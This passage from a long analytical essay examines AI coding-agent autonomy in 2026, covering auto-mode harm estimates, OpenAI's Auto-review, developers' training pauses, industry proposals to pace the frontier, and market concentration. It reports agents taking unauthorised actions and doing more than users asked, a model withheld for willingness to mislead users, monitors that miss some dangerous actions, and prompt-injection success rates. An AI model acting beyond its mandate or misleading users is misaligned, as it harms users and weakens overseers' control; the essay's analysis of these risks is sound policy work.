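If Anthropic's two harm rates are right and hold for sessions in general, a session in auto mode would do, on average, about 38% as much serious harm as one with manual approval. But total harm would still be higher under auto mode if it led to more than about 2.6 times as many sessions (6.3 divided by 2.4).

The relevant increase in use is the part that auto mode itself causes, since coding agents are spreading anyway. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that show signs of them has more than doubled since late 2025. If use would have doubled with manual approval too, auto mode still cuts the total by 62% compared with what would have happened.

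Anthropic says that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more finished code changes than other users. If that means 25% more sessions, total harm is about half of what it would have been. Auto mode may have caused only part of the increase, because the keenest programmers probably switched first. Agents that never waited for people could do up to five times as much work, and if harm grew in proportion, it would nearly double.

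For now the lower figure is more plausible, and based on Anthropic's data, auto mode probably reduces total harm among people who already use Claude Code. That could change if users who no longer have to answer prompts start running ten agents at once or leaving them on overnight, as the robotics company Nuro already does with its research agents. Anthropic also earns more when agents run longer, so it has a financial incentive to encourage those habits.

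Even a low rate of dangerous actions can add up when agents make many decisions. Anthropic's own research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitor that checks actions before they run blocked about one in 47,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Many of those 21,000-plus blocks were presumably false alarms. But if a tenth were real dangers, and the monitor caught 89% of such dangers as the classifier did in the tester study, it missed about 260 dangerous actions.

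The calculation also gives little information about harm to outsiders. Anthropic's examples of severe harm are a deleted database and a company's leaked source code, both of which mainly hurt the user's employer. The figures count only harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, so they leave out cases where an agent harms an outsider by doing what its user wanted.

### Codex and Gemini CLI

OpenAI reached the same diagnosis but has changed its defaults less. Codex starts in a sandbox and asks the user before it goes outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., April 2026) describes an alternative in which a separate agent answers those requests. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720.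 The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

Like Anthropic, Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make people less safe, because people approve what they don't understand or turn the protections off. They caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about permissions, since the sandbox limits haven't changed, but it understates the change in autonomy, because Codex does about 200 times as much between human decisions.

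As of August 2026, users still had to choose Auto-review. OpenAI had made that easier by replacing three settings with one command, according to the practitioner's guide *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). That same month, it was removing an older shortcut that let Codex work in its sandbox without any approval prompts, and it tightened the sandbox, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, and none succeeded against Claude in auto mode. OpenAI has since released a newer version, and a test that one competitor pays for is a poor basis for ranking the two.

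*Overeager Coding Agents*, as summarised in Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, tested four coding products in about 7,500 runs and counted how often each did more than the user had asked. The rates were between 5.4% and 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and between 0.2% and 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue. Removing a single sentence that told Claude Code to get the user's agreement raised its rate from 0% to 17.1%.

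The four products differ in many other ways, so asking may not explain OpenHands' low rate. The Claude Code comparison is more convincing because only one sentence changed. It suggests that an instruction to ask has a benefit Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure. An agent told to ask may attempt fewer things that nobody requested, whether or not the user reads the question.

### Did users or developers drive the change?

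The best evidence that users wanted to stop approving each action comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary.

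Another explanation is that people get tired of approving. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes the trend as a steady build-up of trust, but Anthropic's August announcement describes the same users' approvals as reflexive. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Data on interruptions doesn't settle the question either. Users mostly interrupted Claude to supply missing information or correct it, or because it was slow or doing too much, and none of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous.

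Anthropic also claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It reports that the longest stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that existing models were already capable of working longer. Inside the company, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while people intervened less often. Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

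These findings show that many users could delegate more and still get useful work, but not that doing so would be safe. A model with a five-hour time horizon still fails about half of tasks of that length, and it may do damage while failing. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most people were still using Claude Code in short bursts.

Anthropic uses the study to argue that lawmakers shouldn't require human approval of every action, since this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The tester experiment supports that point, but it isn't evidence against requiring approval for a few serious actions. A company that sells long agent runs would want to avoid either rule.

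Users clearly pushed for fewer approvals first. Many were turning off the prompts before auto mode existed, and its automated check would make them safer if they adopted it. But when Anthropic made auto mode the default, it didn't switch people who had already chosen another setting, and at most showed them one message suggesting auto mode. It automatically switched only those who had never changed the setting, most of whom were still approving actions by hand. Vonk (2026) notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. So the change gave more autonomy to agents whose users hadn't asked for it, and tightened control over the riskiest sessions only where users agreed.

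Changing the default also makes later evidence about users' wishes harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged in its February study that the old default pushed new users towards approving each action. The new one pushes them towards letting agents work unattended, so a rise in unattended work will no longer show that people trust agents more.

Programmers had at least shown that they wanted fewer prompts, and they can test an agent's code before using it. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output can take as much expertise as producing it. The harm and testing figures it published in August cover only Claude Code, yet from October it extended the default to most Claude apps, where the decision is much more the developer's than the users'.

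## When have developers held agents back, and what exactly did they hold back?

Anthropic delayed training its next model by more than a month because of the risk that somebody might steal the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. It told investors about the delay in its share prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Four days earlier, it had announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic was therefore holding back a model that would have powered better agents while giving its current agents more freedom.

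Developers limit autonomy directly when they sell less unsupervised operation than customers would pay for, and only indirectly when they block a dangerous capability, restrict access, pause training or delay a release. The table lists the main cases of 2026. Most of those from July onwards followed incidents in which developers' agents took unauthorised actions during tests.

| Who and when | What it held back | Reason given | How long | Known cost |
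|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Release of Mythos, then open access to Mythos 5 | Misuse by attackers | Four months to release, with limited access afterwards | Part of its lead over rivals |
| OpenAI, August | Training of its latest models | Unauthorised agent actions; GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills | Two weeks; its largest run until 28 August | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, August | Release of GPT-6 Astra, then its advanced cyber abilities | Astra's cyber skills | 27 days from warning to release; cyber access to widen in stages | Some interrupted legitimate work |
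| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Unauthorised agent actions | Several weeks | Not disclosed |
| Meta, by September | Launch of Muse | Safety and security | Apparently until the September launch | None visible |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its strongest models | Unauthorised agent actions | Until new safeguards satisfy OpenAI | Not disclosed |
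| OpenAI, 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Willingness to mislead users | No new date announced | Dots launched on a weaker model |
| Anthropic, by October | Pretraining of its next generation of models | Theft of weights; alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Six weeks in a close race |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of new frontier models | Inadequate misuse filters | Until the filters improve | Some late launches |
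| Anthropic, from November | Use of a new frontier model to help build its successors | Self-improvement too fast to control | 14 days per model | Two weeks of the new model's help |

### What the delays cost

Anthropic probably lost more by holding back Mythos than any developer did in the other cases. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote on X in October that holding the model back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a programmer. Amodei made the estimate months later in defence of his company, but four months is a long time in this market. Anthropic then limited access to Mythos 5, whose June system card said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

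OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra was shorter. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself in 2023, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The framework required stronger safeguards before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

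That was less than four weeks after the warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned Astra arrived. The delay did no obvious commercial damage, since Reuters reported that Astra's reception helped OpenAI narrow the gap with its rivals. The case is still good evidence that a written threshold can slow a company down, because OpenAI had named the condition and the consequence years before it had a valuable model to delay.

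The cost of the training pauses is harder to estimate. OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which included two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses and to expand its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

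Smaller-scale training continued in the meantime. It also continued during Anthropic's delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, citing the notes to Amodei's essay. A developer that keeps experimenting learns things that improve the large run when it starts, so it loses less time than the length of the delay suggests.

Anthropic was due to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

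The sales at risk are large too. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If all of its third-quarter growth of about 45% had depended on new models, running six weeks behind schedule would leave its sales about 16% lower than they would otherwise have been. The true figure must be well below that, because Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. The delay also frees computers, which Anthropic has been short of.

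Tech Trenches fairly objects to the whole calculation because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. I agree, and the disclosure to investors is better evidence than the essay. Anthropic told investors on 26 October that the delay could hurt the business, a month before Amodei presented it as an example of responsible conduct.

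### Did any of this limit autonomy?

One of Astra's safeguards comes close to a limit on agent autonomy. OpenAI runs classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, the task stops. The monitor therefore covers agents that run in other companies' software, where a developer's default settings have no effect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms could interrupt long-running agent tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

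While those interruptions continue, customers get a less autonomous agent than OpenAI could sell. But OpenAI regards them as a fault. It plans to adjust the monitor to reduce unnecessary stops, and it wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger it. OpenAI's aim is to make long unattended runs safe enough to sell.

OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned supervision directly, since a user who returns to finished work has little more than the model's own account of it. Withholding the model from customers kept that danger out of Dots. This is the best support in the table for the idea that developers match an agent's freedom to its trustworthiness. But the decision did not delay Dots, which OpenAI launched the next day on GPT-6 Astra, offering more unsupervised operation than before.

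Earlier that week, OpenAI had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in September 2026. Inference with tool use means running the model as an agent, so for a time OpenAI stopped using its strongest models as agents. This is the most complete limit on autonomy in the table. The pause evidently did not cover the version of Astra that customers used, since Dots ran on it.

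Anthropic's 14-day rule also applies inside the company. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experimental step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Safety and security work is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

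A two-week wait matters little because researchers can keep using the previous model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would matter much more. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and the next versions of Fable and Mythos 48 days apart. If models that advance the frontier finished training that far apart, a 60-day wait would always keep Anthropic's researchers at least one model behind.

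None of these measures set a policy requiring products on sale to stop and consult people more often. During the same months, the companies gave their products more autonomy. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August, about two weeks before it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments. It launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent that can approve code changes, a week before Amodei's November essay. OpenAI turned Dots on by default for Enterprise customers in December.

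The Critical threshold helps explain the pattern. Its two conditions cover what a model could do without human help, not how much unsupervised work OpenAI is selling. A company that uses such a test will hold back models and features that could cause a catastrophe, and will leave the settings of ordinary agents to its product teams.

To limit autonomy instead, a developer could, after a serious incident, cap how many hours an agent may run before a person checks its work, or how many agents one customer may run at once, and raise the cap as test results improve. It could also launch an always-on agent only for jobs on which it had measured the agent's reliability. Both measures would reduce sales somewhat without delaying training.

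### Cutting off a rival

OpenAI has also refused service for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. On 28 August, the day it restarted its large training run, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the code editor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. SpaceX, which makes Grok, had bought Cursor, and OpenAI did not want to supply a rival's coding product. OpenAI would presumably have kept supplying Cursor, with the same agents and approval settings, if SpaceX had not bought it.

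This refusal differs from restraint, though it can look similar from outside because a developer gives up revenue and some agents lose access to a frontier model. It depended on who owned Cursor, not on what Cursor's agents did, and no change to Cursor's software would have reversed it. By contrast, OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities depend on what customers' agents do, and customers can act to have them eased. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a more cautious model, and people who defend computer systems are due to get more access over time through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

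The Cursor decision also weakens the common argument that developers must be sincere because they have turned away business. Companies do that for many reasons, and whether a refusal counts as restraint depends on the condition attached to it.

### What the developers ask for

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed a promise to pause training if a model became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes what replaced it: a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a list of safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

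Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its new policy that a company that pauses alone lets others take the lead. The same month, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It also began to hold back Mythos in February, so in that case it was stricter than the new policy required. Unlike voluntary restraint, though, a promise lets outsiders notice when a company breaks it.

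In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. It did not offer to pause alone, explaining that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). It wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others, and it admitted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The same week, OpenAI took a different position, saying that decisions about rules and safeguards belong to "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

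Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He linked to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and used its name for his own goal of progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. He said his views had changed because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because swarms of agents had shown what they might do without supervision. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers.

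Amodei explained why he had thought a pause pointless in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. Current models would teach them a great deal, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

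- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
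- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

His essay explicitly says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. It also doesn't mean selling less autonomy. He warns about agents acting together with nobody in control, but his proposed remedy is slower growth in what models can do.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the subject had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would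 leave customers' agents at the old level while the developers' own agents kept improving. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as a supporter.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own decision to delay Muse over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. Letting each company decide for itself when a product is ready is a coherent alternative to Amodei's plan, but in Meta's case the public has to trust a judgement that only Meta can check.

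President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause," arguing that China wouldn't. The White House accord that several developers signed at the end of September is voluntary.

Anthropic explained what this meant for investors in its prospectus, filed in October. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will admit evaluators on its own but the rest of the plan must cover the whole industry. Yet Anthropic also disclosed its pretraining delay there, which was a unilateral slowdown. The company seems willing to slow down by weeks for a reason it chooses, but unwilling to promise a longer slowdown.

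In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for a federal law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The assessments would apply when a company starts training a frontier model, when it deploys one internally, and before release. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Neither proposal is mainly about how much today's agents may do without asking.

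### Are they sincere?

The people who run these companies may mean what they say but be unable to act on it alone. The racing model described earlier predicts this, since each team cuts its precautions in case the others do. Some of the evidence comes from people with little to gain from saying it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that his own company had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both.

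Anthropic has also acted on some of what it advocates. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Rivals haven't clearly paused. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

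Another interpretation is that the companies ask for limits because they don't expect to get them. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June position "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse. An analysis from Fudan University describes the conditional pause as part of a longer effort to build a reputation for safety, alongside work on defence and policy. The timing also raises suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of his second essay, though Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

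Suppose a company promises to pause if all its rivals do, thinks there is a 2% chance of that happening, and expects a joint pause to cost it $10 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $200 million, less than one day of Anthropic's sales at their October rate. A company would make that promise whether it badly wanted a joint pause or only wanted the credit.

A joint slowdown might even raise developers' profits, just as the three sellers in the earlier example earned more by agreeing to sell less. Developers would spend less on training runs, and none would lose customers to a rival that kept going. So even a company that lobbied hard for a joint pause could be acting in its own interest. The pause could still be a good idea, but the lobbying would be weak evidence that the company was concerned about safety.

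Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" gives companies a reason to act before their rivals do. Anthropic adopts a careful practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and other companies copy the practice to avoid losing people. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic. The quick match on evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the method works best when Anthropic stays near the front, and that staying there speeds up the race Anthropic wants to slow. He also thinks the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still far from good enough.

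### Conduct that would tell them apart

Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, says OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Bores is an opponent, but his accusation concerns specific bills, so readers can check it against lobbying records. If he is right, OpenAI asked for national rules while resisting a rule that was close to becoming law. That resistance would reveal more about its position than its support for national rules that were unlikely to pass. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

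Amodei does better on this test, at least on paper. He wants a federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Both positions expose Anthropic to more rules and more lawsuits. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would ask Congress to replace the state laws and shield firms that complied. Anthropic's lobbying may not match his essay, so the real test will be whether the company supports a bill on those terms when a weaker one is more likely to pass.

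If the evaluators learned the planned date of each large training run in advance and could publish any change, outsiders would not have to take the company's word for a delay. Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A sincere company might also want to protect its trade secrets, but that would not explain withholding a date it later announces in an essay.

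Product settings are a lower-stakes test of a developer's restraint than training. A developer that delays a model by six weeks may never recover its lead, but it can tighten a permission setting and loosen it again in a day. The argument that nobody can slow down alone is therefore strong for training runs and much weaker for default settings. After the summer's incidents, a company afraid of unsupervised agents could at least have made its own agents stop more often. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so across its products, although both paused training at considerable inconvenience.

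The developers may still be sincere. They may believe that the serious dangers are stolen weights, cyberattacks and models that help build their successors, and that an agent sorting bug reports is a minor risk. Anthropic's data on auto mode give it some reason to think that extra prompts would protect nobody. But in that case the developers want to restrain models, which does little for an outsider harmed by an ordinary agent.

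The next clear test comes in January 2027. Amodei has promised to extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment. If Anthropic starts on time, that won't show whether it cares about more than its reputation. If it waits longer while OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model, it will have accepted a competitive disadvantage that a company interested only in its reputation probably wouldn't.

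## Does concentration make autonomy spread faster or slower?

A developer can pause training for weeks without slowing the spread of unattended agents, because that spread depends mostly on who can get the agents already on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI offered Dots, its always-on agents, only on ChatGPT's Pro plan and a few business plans. Nine weeks later, it added them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and no startup could have offered such agents to that many people so quickly. But more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so about nine in ten still can't get a Dot, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they ever will be able to.

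Cost probably explains much of that limit. At the 49 cents estimated earlier for a cached 25-step run, giving every paying customer one run a day would cost OpenAI about $18 billion a year, and giving every weekly user one run a day would cost about $215 billion. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter.

### What could make it faster

A firm's default settings reach more users when there are few sellers. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, the change applied to everyone on the affected plans who had never changed the setting. If fifty firms each had 2% of the market, the same shift would take fifty decisions, and some firms would probably decide against it.

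Large firms can also afford to train models for long tasks. Training costs about the same however many people use the model. A $1 billion training run would cost $10 per customer for a firm with 100 million customers but $1,000 per customer for a firm with a million, so the smaller firm wouldn't attempt it. Size also helps firms attract partners. OpenAI worked with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa to build the payment service that lets Dots buy things, and few startups could bring those four companies together.

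Rivals copy each other quickly. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, after Claude Code, and in early 2026 it had less than a quarter of Claude Code's weekly users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). OpenAI then released a stronger model, a desktop app for running several agents at once and a feature that lets Codex operate other programs on a user's computer. Codex's weekly users grew from about 600,000 to 5 million in five months.

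董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that in July, hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% and extended a promotional price. OpenAI reset its own customers' limits and kept an earlier five-hour cap switched off. Usage limits are one of the few things that shorten agent runs under a flat fee, and both companies loosened theirs within days. This competitive pressure can exist among a handful of firms, but a monopolist would have no rival to respond to.

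Finally, the leaders' example can make autonomy look normal. A paper from OpenAI reports that 98% of its employees use Codex and that use by non-developers has grown 137-fold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every figure comes from OpenAI, and a multiple as large as 137 usually means use started near zero. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running 16 or more. An executive elsewhere could easily take these figures as a sign of how competent staff will soon work. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their tokens, know the product unusually well and can ask the people who built it for help.

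### What could make it slower

Textbook economics suggests that having only a few sellers would slow the spread of autonomy through higher prices. In the earlier example, three firms sold 60 hours of agent work, while a very large number of firms sold 80. That effect is hard to see at the moment, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices in 2026, but it could return if weaker rivals dropped out.

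Gatekeepers can also withhold models. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos kept every agent that would have run on it at a lower level for months. Developers' refusals to supply particular customers, such as Windsurf and Cursor, have instead been about competition. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose legally barring model providers from cutting off customers for competing with them, or discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality.

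Such a rule would still let a developer refuse a customer whose agents were dangerous, provided it applied the same standard to its own products. Anthropic couldn't, for instance, require outside coding tools to ask before every command while Claude Code ran in auto mode. The rule would make it harder to use safety as a pretext, but it might also discourage developers from setting any standard.

Companies that control other chokepoints can also slow agents down. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes how Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own, until the Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures. Blocking rivals may slow the spread of agents in general, but it helps the blocking company's own agents spread.

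Concentration also leaves governments with fewer companies to regulate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that international regulation could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits trade in nuclear equipment, controls goods that each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore make access to chips conditional on following safety rules.

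Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if better algorithms, or training across many sites, make large data centres less necessary. His proposals apply to the computing power used to train a model, so they would cover the model inside an agent but not a scaffold that lets it act without asking permission, which anyone can write.

### When buyers will pay more

In the earlier example, buyers wanted agents equally whether three firms or very many sold them. The price of an hour started at 100 and fell by 1 with each hour sold, and each hour cost 20 to supply. If concentration raises what buyers will pay, so that the price starts at A instead of 100, three firms sell 0.75 × (A − 20) hours. That is more than the 80 hours sold in the fragmented market when A is above about 127.

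With n firms, A has to rise by 80/n for the concentrated market to catch up.

| Sellers | Hours sold when the price starts at 100 | Starting price at which they sell 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 180 |
| Two | 53 | 140 |
| Three | 60 | 127 |
| Five | 67 | 116 |
| Ten | 73 | 108 |

A monopolist would have to raise demand drastically to outsell a fragmented market, but five firms would need to raise it by only 16%. Firms in a concentrated market could also catch up by finding more buyers who value agents as much as existing buyers do. Three firms would need a third more buyers, and an agent that comes with an app people already use could plausibly attract that many.

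Several things could raise A. An agent that finishes more jobs unaided is worth more per hour, and large firms can pay for the training. People may trust a familiar company with their email and bank card sooner than a startup. An agent that connects to 10,000 apps also has more uses than one that connects to 50. Advertising could raise A too, though the effect of the number of sellers is less obvious in that case.

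If a campaign promoting agents in general raised A from 100 to 110, profits in the example would rise by 425 for a single seller and by about 106 for each of three sellers. If the campaign cost 200, the single seller would pay for it. None of the three would pay for it alone, because two thirds of the benefit would go to its rivals, although all three would gain by sharing the cost. In a market with very many sellers, no seller makes a profit that could fund it. A large company is therefore more likely to spend money persuading the public to hand work to agents. In practice, though, much advertising only moves customers between brands and leaves A unchanged.

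Whether the rise in A benefits society also depends on its cause. At an A of 127, three firms sell the same 80 hours that the fragmented market sold at 100, and each hour still causes 50 in external harm. If agents have really become more useful, those hours are worth about 1,300 to society after all costs, compared with −800 before. If the firms have merely persuaded buyers to buy them, the figure is still −800.

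The comparison also assumes that A wouldn't rise in a fragmented market. If it rose to 115 because small firms shared good open-source tools, three large firms would need an A of about 147 to outsell them. Nobody has measured A for agents in either kind of market, so the example can show how much concentration would have to raise demand for three large firms to sell more, but not whether it raises demand that much.

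### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best counter-example to the idea that large developers lead on agent autonomy. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published this free, open-source agent in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and has cleared inboxes, booked restaurants and checked people in for flights. According to FitzGerald, a part called the Gateway holds the user's memory files and connections and sends each request to whichever model the user prefers. Users can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or to an open-weight model with a one-line command.

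Steinberger had expected a large company to build something like his agent. According to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer that he had shown the companies the future and wanted them to build it, and then he built it himself. He was encouraged when the agent solved problems he hadn't programmed it for, such as transcribing voice messages. The companies had models capable of this work but hadn't yet built such a product with them. So concentration among model developers did not prevent a much more autonomous product from appearing, and may have made it easier, because one programmer could rent a frontier model by the token. Anthropic objected to an earlier name, Clawdbot, which resembled Claude, but changing the name did not affect what the agent could do.

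OpenClaw also had far fewer safeguards than the large developers' agents. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes such agents as insecure by default, because one loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons from strangers and privileged access to the computer. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's own security adviser, said he would "by no means" give such an agent unfettered access to his business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*.

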